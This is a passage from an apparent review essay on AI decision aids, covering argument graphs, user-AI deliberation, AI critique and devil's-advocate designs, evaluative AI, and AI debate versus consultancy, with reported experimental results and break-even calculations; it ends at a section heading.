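Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether checking and correcting arguments takes longer than doing the task alone, whether people can find the mistakes, and whether their decisions improve. They also note that language models do well at individual steps of building an argument but worse when they have to chain the steps together, because errors accumulate.

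### Whose reasons the graph contains

Supporters of these systems call the graph a "faithful" explanation because anyone can redo the calculation and confirm that the verdict follows from the arguments and scores. A chatbot's explanation, by contrast, may leave out what actually produced its answer. But the graph's advantage applies only to the last step. A language model wrote the arguments and assigned the scores, and the graph does not show how. The model might have been biased towards a conclusion from the start and produced scores that supported it.

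The scores are also unstable. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B score several paraphrases of the same argument. The scores had a variance of 0.013, which means they typically differed from their average by about 0.11. Much smaller differences can change a verdict. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a system predicted which side had won over more of the audience in a debate. Two rebuttals raised the score for the claim that one side had won from 0.492 to 0.526, which changed the verdict.

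The meaning of a score is also unclear. In the treatment example by Yin, Miller and colleagues, a symptom's starting score can represent its severity. In Argumentative LLMs, the starting score combines whether an argument is true with how well it supports or refutes the claim, so a user who thinks an argument is true but unimportant can change only one number. Han and colleagues separated the two judgements in their own system, and accuracy rose from 76.7 to 78.4 percent.

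Neither number represents how bad each kind of mistake would be. To account for that, users would also need to be able to move the 0.5 threshold.

Training a scoring model to produce more accurate verdicts can make its scores less reliable as a measure of argument quality. Freedman and colleagues trained a model by comparing the computed verdicts with the correct ones and adjusting the scores to reduce the error. The version with the most accurate verdicts in one test was worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments by quality (a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers also trained it to rank arguments well, the correlation rose to 0.92, but verdict accuracy on that test fell from 67.7 to 58.4 percent. Scores that produce accurate verdicts may therefore mislead users about which arguments are strong.

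Users can correct the arguments they see more easily than they can notice missing ones. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on questions debated in the *New York Times*. People more often followed one paragraph of rebuttal with another (21.2 percent against 10.9), while the models more often moved straight from a rebuttal to a proposed solution (36.1 percent against 18.2). This suggests that a model may not develop objections as far as a human opponent would, though the study examined essays rather than argument graphs.

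### Accuracy

Argumentative LLMs would be easier to recommend if building the graph made verdicts more accurate. In the original tests, it did not. These are averages of the published results for seven language models on three sets of claims, using the smaller graphs:

| Method | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 66.4 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 68.1 |
| Asking for its confidence in the claim | 65.7 |
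| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at the model's confidence | 66.0 |

When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy was about six points lower than when the researchers asked the model directly. Using the model's own confidence as the claim's starting score closed most of that gap, but accuracy was then hardly better than with that confidence alone. Adding a second layer of arguments raised average accuracy by about 1.1 points when the claim started at 0.5 and lowered it by about 0.6 when it started at the model's confidence. The version that performs about as well as ordinary prompting therefore relies on a number the user cannot trace to any reason.

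Those models are now old and were small even then, but newer ones have the same problem. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer 2,186 yes/no questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions, based on their transcripts. The model got 74.4 percent right when asked directly, but only 65.7 percent when used in Argumentative LLMs with one layer of arguments and 64.6 percent with two. This comparison puts the method at some disadvantage, because the claims started at 0.5, the setting that did worse in the original tests. A related system that builds its graph from retrieved documents also did worse than a language model that read the same documents directly.

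More specialised designs do better. Han and colleagues' own system for debates generates arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and takes its starting value from a second AI model. Its accuracy was 78.4 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the second model alone. When DeepSeek decided from the same graph, scores and starting value, accuracy was 75.1 percent, so the fixed rule used the arguments better than the language model did.

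In the 2026 experiments by Freedman and colleagues, which allowed "uncertain" as a third answer, an untrained argument system got 58.5 percent of 750 claims right, compared with 63.5 percent for direct answers. Training raised the argument system to 67.7 percent and direct answers to 65.9 percent. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, the best direct method scored slightly higher than the argument system, at 48.5 percent against 47.1, with each type of answer counting equally.

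The gains in Han and colleagues' system were largest when the second AI model had low confidence in its answer. When its confidence was at least 80 percent, adding the arguments corrected 25 wrong answers but made 33 right ones wrong.

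## Experiments in which people argue with the AI

A graph of arguments lets a doctor attack one reason for a treatment and see the recommendation change. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) let people do something similar with sliders and a chat window. They asked 153 people in the United States, all of whom had been admitted to a graduate programme, to predict whether a university would accept each of four applicants. Each profile listed details such as grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters. Some participants worked alone. Others made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and how much each detail had counted towards it, and could then revise their prediction. The rest discussed each applicant with the AI.

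People in the discussion group first set a slider for each detail to show how much they thought it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI's figures then appeared next to theirs, and the chat started from the largest differences. Participants could defend their own figure or question the AI's. A language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the replies, but the facts in them came from a simple statistical model and the data behind it.

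The AI could also give way. The language model scored each argument a participant made from 0 to 1, on criteria such as clarity, evidence and logic. The software then updated the AI's figure:

new figure = [(1 − *U*) × AI's figure + *S* × participant's figure] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *S* is the score of the participant's argument and *U* is the AI's uncertainty, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the participant thinks they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and the argument scores 0.8, the AI's figure drops from 13 to 4. If the argument scores only 0.2, the figure drops to 9.4. The language model's score is the only check on the argument's quality, so a fluent mistake can change the AI's figure more than a clumsy but correct point. Of the 48 participants in the group, 11 thought the AI changed its figures too much, and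 13 were unsure why or how it changed them.

| | Explained recommendation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance ratio | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Under-reliance ratio | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Switch fraction | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Median time per applicant | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Compared with the explained recommendation, discussion reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy, and the small rise in under-reliance could be due to chance. But people who discussed applicants with the AI were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, whose accuracy fell between that of the two groups in the table. The explained recommendation may have made people slightly less accurate while making them more confident, so the advantage of discussion may be partly that it did less harm. People who argued with the AI mostly kept their own view. Their median weight of advice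 was 0.09, compared with 0.54 for those who saw the explained recommendation.

At these rates, discussion produces one extra right decision for about every 14 applicants and adds about 200 seconds per applicant, or roughly 46 minutes per extra right decision. A university might accept that for a few disputed applicants, but probably not for thousands of routine ones.

The choice of applicants also favoured discussion. The AI was right about 80 percent of applicants in a general test, but Ma and colleagues picked four that both people and the AI found difficult, and the AI was right about only half of them. When half of the advice is wrong, ignoring more of it does little harm. They chose hard cases because they think deliberation is unnecessary when either the person or the AI is already very good at the task. They warn that the results may not hold for easier cases.

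It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. Both groups with AI made a prediction before they saw the advice, so deciding first cannot explain the difference between them. But only the discussion group seems to have rated every detail in advance, and it spent seven times as long on each applicant. The typical discussion had two rounds. The experiment had no group that spent the same time setting sliders and writing down reasons without getting a reply, so the sliders may explain much of the difference.

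During the conversations, 15 of the 48 participants spotted bias in the AI's figures, something an accuracy score does not capture. The AI gave applicants from the United States 11 points for their country and took 4 points from applicants from Asia. One participant asked why an applicant's Asian origin counted as a negative. Accuracy in this task means agreement with the decisions in a simulated dataset. If those decisions also favour Americans, a participant who refuses to count nationality can score lower as a result.

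### Criticising the user's own argument

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built an AI that criticises the user's reasoning and never reveals its own answer. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for less than 100,000 dollars, between 100,000 and 200,000, or more. They ticked the features that had led them to their answer and stated how confident they were.

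Suppose a user predicts a high price for a house because of its living area and good overall condition, with 76 percent confidence. The AI calculates a 67 percent chance of a high price from those two features alone. It then repeats the calculation with one feature added or removed. Adding the three bedrooms raises the figure to 78 percent, so the program treats them as support that the user has overlooked. It asks how the bedrooms would change the user's confidence before showing its own 11-point rise and the change of about 3 points in the historical sales data. The user can then revise the prediction, the list of features or the confidence.

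The program uses the same method to find other weaknesses. If removing a feature raises the AI's confidence in the user's answer, the program warns that this feature may not support the answer. If another set of features makes a different price band more likely than chance, the program presents those features as a rival argument. Users respond with sliders and tick boxes, but they cannot challenge the AI's reasons.

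In the experiment, 402 people each judged 20 houses. Those who got help worked alone on the first five and the last five, and had the AI for the ten in between. The AI was right about 80 percent of the houses. These are the main results for people who got a direct recommendation with an explanation and for people who got criticism:

| | Explained recommendation | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Same final answer as the AI when it was wrong | 0.67 | 0.54 |
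| Different final answer from the AI when it was right | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after initial disagreement | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Tian and colleagues call the first row over-reliance and the second under-reliance. But people in the criticism group never saw the AI's answer, so they couldn't defer to it. Much of the 0.54 must come from people and the AI making the same mistake about the same house, which makes it a poor measure of how far the criticism itself misled anyone.

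People who got criticism did not differ significantly in accuracy from people who got recommendations or people who worked alone. People who got recommendations were significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. The rates in the table imply that at most about 70 percent of final answers were right with recommendations and 67 percent with criticism, so both groups did worse than the AI.

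Criticism reduced over-reliance only among people who said they knew something about the housing market, people who described themselves as very familiar with AI, and people with at least a bachelor's degree. Knowing about houses probably helps people judge whether an extra bedroom matters, instead of having to take the AI's word for it or ignore it. But these groups also differ from other participants in many other ways, and some are small. Only 93 participants were very familiar with AI, and they were divided among three kinds of help and a group that worked alone. They also did unusually badly when working alone or with direct recommendations, which left them more room to improve.

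Of the 102 users who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would rather have had a direct recommendation, and 22 preferred the criticism. Those who preferred it often mentioned having more control over the decision or thinking harder about it. Others complained of too much information, and some said the criticism made them doubt themselves. Users who received criticism also rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who received recommendations did.

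### When the trade pays off

Criticism made people agree less with the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right in eight cases out of ten, the rates above imply:

- wrong answers avoided: 2 × (0.670 − 0.543) = 0.25 per ten cases
- right answers missed: 8 × (0.281 − 0.202) = 0.63 per ten cases

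The 0.25 is an upper limit because, with three price bands, someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer may pick the other wrong one. Criticism therefore adds at least 0.38 errors per ten cases compared with the explained recommendation, or about 4 percentage points. This is consistent with the finding that the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and people behave in the same way whatever *p* is, the gains and losses balance when:

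0.127 × (1 − *p*) = 0.079 × *p*

This gives *p* = 0.62, so the method improves accuracy only if the AI is right in about 62 percent of cases or fewer. If only half of the avoided mistakes turn into right answers, the break-even point falls to about 45 percent. A developer could still reserve the criticism for cases in which the AI has low confidence, as Tian and colleagues suggest, provided the AI does make more mistakes in those cases.

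The same calculation for the admissions experiment gives a break-even point of 86 percent, which looks much better. But that figure depends on the rise in under-reliance from 0.29 to 0.32, which is too small to estimate reliably from four applicants per person. If the true rise were 10 points instead of 3, the break-even point would be 64 percent. People might also behave differently with a better AI, because more of its arguments would be good.

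These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the criticism does as much good as harm if following a wrong answer is about 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. High stakes do not guarantee such a difference, because a patient with a malignant tumour goes untreated both when the doctor accepts the software's wrong verdict of benign and when the doctor rejects its correct verdict of malignant. A hospital would need to know which kinds of mistake its software makes before concluding that more scepticism is safer.

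### Chatbots that explain themselves

Conversation can also have the opposite effect on reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications with an AI that was right on seven of them. Participants first decided alone and then saw the AI's recommendation. One group got no explanation, and another had a dashboard with five kinds, including which features mattered most and what change to the application would reverse the AI's answer.

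The remaining groups got the same explanations through a chatbot. In the basic version, users picked their questions from a menu. An adapted version directed them to the three features they had named as most important in their own decision. In a third version, users could type any question, and a GPT-4 agent chose the explanations and put them into fluent prose.

| Interface | RAIR (wrong answers corrected) | RSR (right answers kept) | Accuracy | Average length of session |
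|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chatbot with the user's own features | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

When the AI wrongly disagreed with people who had the right answer, those given no explanation kept their answer more than half the time, while those who talked to the language-model agent kept it about one time in nine. People did significantly worse with each of the four explanation interfaces than with no explanation, but among the chatbots, only the agent was also significantly worse than the dashboard. The evidence against conversation in general is therefore weaker than the evidence against this agent.

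The results for the agent also call for caution. He and colleagues added it as a follow-up to their preregistered experiment. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so each person's RSR depends on three cases at most. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between the interfaces, because people with explanations tended to accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice.

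Talking to the agent did not help people understand the AI either. He and colleagues asked participants to name the three features that mattered most and compared their choices with the AI's ranking. Users of the agent did significantly worse than users of the dashboard or either menu chatbot, even though they spent the longest on the study. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

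### Defending an answer or examining it

Discussion reduced over-reliance in the admissions experiment, but the chatbot in the loan experiment increased it. The most obvious difference is that conversations with the loan chatbot were about explaining a recommendation already on the screen. Users could ask which features had produced it or what would have changed it, but they could not get the AI to withdraw it by objecting. Nearly everything they learned was about how the AI had reached its answer, which may have made the answer seem better founded than it was.

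In the admissions experiment, participants put their own figures next to the AI's, and the chat focused on where they differed. Participants might find that the AI had a poor reason for one of its figures, or that it backed down when challenged, and either would suggest that it could be wrong about that applicant. Participants trusted this AI less than the one that only gave recommendations with explanations (4.5 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), and 21 of the 48 said the discussion had helped them identify problems with the AI.

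Bringing up users' own reasons is apparently not enough to stop them from abandoning right answers. The adapted loan chatbot compared each user's three chosen features with the AI's explanations, yet users kept their right answers only 26 percent of the time. They could see that the AI weighted features differently than they did, but they could not use this to change its output.

Using a language model doesn't determine the result either, since both the admissions chat and the loan agent used one to write their replies. The model's strength may still matter. GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards, and participants complained that its replies failed to engage with their reasoning. A current model would probably argue better, including when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that students accepted a wrong answer far more often when a language model argued for it than when they only read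 a message stating it. So over-reliance might not drop if the admissions experiment were repeated with a stronger model.

Other differences could also explain the opposite results. The AI was right half the time about the applicants and 70 percent of the time about the loans, and participants may have known more about graduate admissions than about credit. To test whether the design is responsible, researchers would have to give people the same cases and the same AI, and vary only whether it defends its answer or lets people challenge it.

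### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group or decision-maker favours. Companies have long assigned this role to a person to stop a team from agreeing too quickly. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) say that people often do the job badly because they struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and that colleagues may dislike them for it. Being disliked is not a problem for an AI. Han and Martelaro cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model in this role improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions.

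Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI devil's advocate on individuals. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment and politics, a task people could do alone with about 80 percent accuracy. The devil's advocate highlighted words that counted against the participant's choice and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the participant. The researchers compared this with direct AI recommendations, and tested both at AI accuracies of 65 and 90 percent.

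With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations. With the stronger AI, people who got recommendations were more accurate than those who got the devil's advocate, and they rejected correct advice less often. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate with either AI. Each version had only about 23 users, so these comparisons are rough, but they fit the break-even calculation for criticism, in which opposing the AI's advice does more harm when more of that advice is correct.

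When an AI objects to every answer, the mere fact that it objects also doesn't help the person identify which answers are wrong. Suppose someone classifies 100 news items and gets 80 right, and the AI objects to all 100 answers. If its objections lead the person to correct half of the 20 mistakes, they gain 10 right answers. They end up with more right answers overall only if they keep more than 70 of the 80 that were already right.

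An AI that objects only when it disagrees gives people more information. Suppose a person answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the AI is right 90 percent of the time, with mistakes independent of the person's. The AI will object to at least 18 of the person's 20 mistakes and only 8 of the 80 right answers, so an objection is a good reason to look again. But silence then signals agreement, so people may stop checking the answers the AI doesn't object to.

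Steady opposition makes more sense when there is no correct answer and the aim is to find considerations the user has missed. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to plan a redesign of a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected on their work without guidance. Others followed written instructions for thinking through conflicts between the people affected. The rest received two rounds of objections from an AI, each written from the viewpoint of someone with a stake in the site. One objection was that older residents might not use a smartphone or computer, and one student changed a chatbot so that it could transfer people to the city's call centre.

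Students who faced the AI's objections then edited an average of 1.9 of their ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with written instructions and 0.5 for those who reflected without guidance. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, and both gave the same average rating for how far they had reconsidered what makes a design effective. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being asked the right questions, which written instructions can also provide.

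The AI seemed to help students turn worries into changes. Students with the written instructions added an average of only 0.8 new ideas, significantly fewer than the 2.1 added by those who reflected without guidance. Some of them said they could no longer tell whether the people affected would approve. Students with the AI added 1.3, which did not differ significantly from either group. However, more edits do not necessarily make a better design, and the researchers did not have outside experts rate the results. They warn that students may regard an idea as tested once it has survived the AI's objections, even though no real resident has commented on it.

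### Questions instead of statements

Some designers want the AI to ask questions rather than take a side. The reflection machines that Jovchevski and colleagues recommend belong to this family. Fischer (2024), in *Questioning AI*, describes how one might work for a doctor who is choosing a treatment with the help of software:

- It could ask whether a symptom that contributed 62 percent to the recommendation is really that relevant.
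- It could ask whether the doctor would still choose the same treatment if the patient were three years older, which might expose an arbitrary age limit in the software.
- It could ask about the strongest evidence for another option.
- It could ask about information the software lacks, such as the result of a scan that nobody has ordered yet, or what the patient wants.

If the doctor answers that a pain score in the records is far too high, the software should ideally let the doctor correct it and then show how the recommendation changes. Fischer expects such questions to reduce over-reliance and help doctors account for their decisions, but this was a proposal, and nobody had fully built or evaluated the system at the time.

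The evidence for the approach comes from simpler designs. Fischer cites a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, as do Tian and colleagues. In that experiment, people were better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI asked whether a conclusion followed from a reason than when it stated that it did. This method suits flaws that people can detect by thinking about the sentence in front of them. A doctor also needs medical knowledge to tell whether a diagnosis follows from a symptom, which a question cannot supply.

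The program in the house-price experiment asked people how their confidence would change if they considered one more feature, which partly tests Fischer's more demanding questions. People who answered became less likely to share the AI's mistakes, but they also missed more right answers. The program combined its questions with suggestions and data, so it is unclear which of these had the effect. Ghosh and colleagues got better results by asking people to identify the unstated assumptions in an AI's plan, but their what-if questions brought no clear benefit. The content of the question seems to matter more than whether the AI asks one.

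Questions about missing information are the most promising part of Fischer's proposal, because they draw on information that the user has and the software lacks. In a pilot for the admissions experiment, 34 percent of participants' points rested on experience or belief rather than on the data. For example, one participant said that the statement of purpose deserved more weight because it was the only place where applicants could show who they were. The finished system could change the AI's figures in response to such a point but had no data for discussing it. Ten of the 48 users said the AI failed to consider human reasoning. Letting people object is of limited use if the software can respond only to objections that its data covers.

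### What remains when the AI is gone

Arguing with an AI might be worth the extra time if it taught people to decide better on their own. The house-price experiment tested this by having participants judge five houses alone before any help and five alone afterwards. No form of help, including criticism, improved people's judgments significantly more than working alone throughout. People who got criticism seemed to improve most while they still had the AI, judging by their answers before each round of criticism, but this difference could be due to chance and had faded by the last five houses.

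Tian and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been too tired at the end to do their best. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because ten houses gave participants little practice and each test had only five houses, so a single lucky guess changed a person's score by 20 percentage points.

In the admissions experiment, accuracy tended to rise from one applicant to the next in the discussion group (p = 0.051) but not in the group with explained recommendations. This trend doesn't establish that people learned to judge applicants, because they had the AI's help throughout and may only have become better at using the chat.

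In a 2025 study, dialogue with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. When an AI explains why a story is false, it does the checking that the person would have to do alone next time.

Socratic tutoring programs, which ask questions step by step, aim to avoid this by making students do more of the work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer such a mode. Tian and colleagues point out that the questions usually follow the AI's route to the answer. A student can reach the end by responding to each prompt without learning how to choose the next step or find a mistake in their own argument. A fair test would give students new problems some weeks after taking the tutor away, and compare their results with those of a group that had practised for the same amount of time without the AI.

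## Experiments that show both sides of the case

The AIs in the previous experiments mostly defended an answer, or attacked or questioned the user's. An AI can also give the reasons on each side and let the user decide. This seems to address over-reliance directly, because the user has no recommendation to defer to. Whether it improves decisions depends on how people use the reasons and how good the AI's recommendation would have been.

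### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but rarely offers an opinion. When Miller asked an audience which they would prefer, all but three of more than 100 people chose Prudence. People with a task to finish may feel differently, as did most of the participants in Tian and colleagues' experiment who got only criticism from the AI.

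Miller calls Prudence's method evaluative AI. The user picks an option, the software shows the evidence for and against it, and the user can then examine another option in the same way. A prototype for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis. The lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

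Miller thinks ordinary explanations encourage people to fixate on the recommended diagnosis, because they give reasons for it and against the others. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is supposed to supply evidence against whatever conclusion the user has jumped to.

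Miller recommends the method for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for them. One risk is that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and another is that the method gives people more to take in. Narrowing the list is also a weak point, because if the software leaves out the correct diagnosis, the doctor may never ask for the evidence on it.

### House prices and incomes

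The argument graphs described earlier are one way to produce evidence for and against an option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a simpler one. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and calculated a weight of evidence for six features of each house:

weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is if the option is right ÷ how common it is if the option is wrong)

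Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20 percent of other houses. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives a weight of 1.1, so good construction supports a high price. A feature that is more common among the other houses gets a negative weight and counts against a high price.

One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence on it. A second group saw the evidence on all three price bands but no answer. A third saw the evidence on the AI's answer without being told what the answer was.

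| | Answer with its evidence | Evidence on every option | Evidence on a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% | 41.3% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0.295 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes | 18.6 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. People who saw the evidence on every option had significantly better scores than either of the other groups and took no longer.

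However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Compared with people who saw the AI's recommendation, people who saw all the evidence gave up to 20.6 fewer wrong answers per 100 cases in which the AI was wrong, but 6.6 fewer right answers per 100 in which it was right. By the break-even calculation used earlier for criticism, these effects balance when the AI is right about 76 percent of the time. With a more accurate AI than that, people who saw its recommendation would be right more often than people who saw all the evidence.

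Users could also work out the AI's recommendation by adding up the evidence. Le and colleagues made all the options equally likely at the start, so the AI's answer was the option with the highest total weight. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Even without a recommendation, this evidence led every participant who saw it to choose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". Choosing medium was reasonable, because nothing in the evidence pointed to the right answer.

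Le and colleagues had no group that worked without AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included one, along with groups that saw a recommendation, the evidence, or both. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. In the evaluative version, participants had to click a button to see the evidence for and against.

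That version did not significantly improve the estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Four estimates per person may be too few to reveal a small benefit. Kornowicz kept the number low so that each could earn a higher bonus, since Miller intended the method for rare and important decisions. The display may also explain why the result differs from that of Le and colleagues, who showed some evidence by default. Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it, which made it easy for uninterested users to skip. Tian and colleagues also showed people the case for and against, and found no lasting improvement in their unaided judgements.

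### How much evidence people demand

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the example of forensic analysts who use AI to identify suspects. An analyst who accepts a match on weak evidence will accuse more innocent people than one who demands strong evidence, but will miss fewer guilty ones.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell real matches from false ones and how readily they say yes. The hit rate *H* is the share of real matches that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of false matches that they accept. Then:

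- sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- decision criterion: *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *Z*(0.5) is 0, *Z*(0.84) is about 1 and *Z*(0.16) is about −1. A person with a higher *d*′ is better at telling the two kinds of match apart, and a person with a higher *c* demands more evidence before saying yes.

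Suppose two analysts each judge 100 real matches and 100 false ones:

| | *H* | *F* | Right answers out of 200 | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 0.69 | 0.16 | 153 | 1.49 | 0.25 |
| Ready analyst | 0.84 | 0.31 | 153 | 1.49 | −0.25 |

Their accuracy and sensitivity are identical, but the ready analyst accuses 31 innocent people and the cautious one accuses 16.

Benk and Miller looked for such differences among 290 people in the UK who did word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. Some participants got recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a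 control group had no AI.

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 1.16 without AI, and lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, 0.34 with an explained one, and 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools. With the tools but no recommendation, it was lower by only 0.09, which did not differ significantly from having no AI. The tools therefore did little to cancel the effect of a recommendation when people had both.

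People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those given only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds.

Benk and Miller regard the lower criterion as a hidden bias, because a person who oversees an AI should keep a stable standard of evidence. But the criterion stayed well above zero in every group. If real and false themes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a criterion of zero gives the most correct answers. In that case, people without AI demanded too much evidence, and the recommendations moved them closer to the best criterion. A high criterion suits a criminal investigation, where a false accusation may be worse than a missed suspect, but not cancer screening. The worry is that the interface may change the user's standard without the user deciding to.

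The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is also uncertain. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the gap of 0.10 between that design and a bare recommendation could be due to chance. Only its gap with the explained recommendation is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise offers no protection, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. Their participants were members of the public, so to show that the conclusion holds for professionals, researchers would have to test whether a recommendation lowers experts' criterion as much as novices'.

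### Two AIs and a judge

Evaluative AI has one system present both sides. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A layperson may not spot a false claim by one system, but an equally capable opponent has the knowledge and the incentive to expose it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer.

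Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, exchanged three rounds of messages with two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. All the AIs were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. A consultant had a 50 percent chance of arguing for the right answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these results in percent of right answers:

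| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered accuracy among mainstream judges and raised it somewhat among sceptical ones. Accuracy among mainstream judges was therefore 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies, so debate's advantage came largely from judges keeping answers that were already right.

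*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from one debate how to judge the next.

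People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. In that group, 58.4 percent answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing, so the experiment did not show that people could apply what they had read to related questions.

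Some of the improvement from 41.3 percent may have come from debates unsettling people and making them guess, which would move accuracy towards 50 percent. By a rough calculation, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing in a group of this size. When the people who read a debate before a group discussion are included, 61.3 percent of the larger pool were right after the debate, which is too many to attribute to guessing. The most confident judges did better, with about 75 percent right. The discussions did not improve accuracy, but combining separate judgements in a vote weighted by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

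Carro and colleagues review earlier results, which are mixed. Debate tended to beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In one such experiment, by Khan and colleagues, non-experts answered up to 88 percent of questions correctly. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer directly. Debate seems to help mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, which is also the usual reason for asking an AI for advice.

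### A consultant who is wrong half the time

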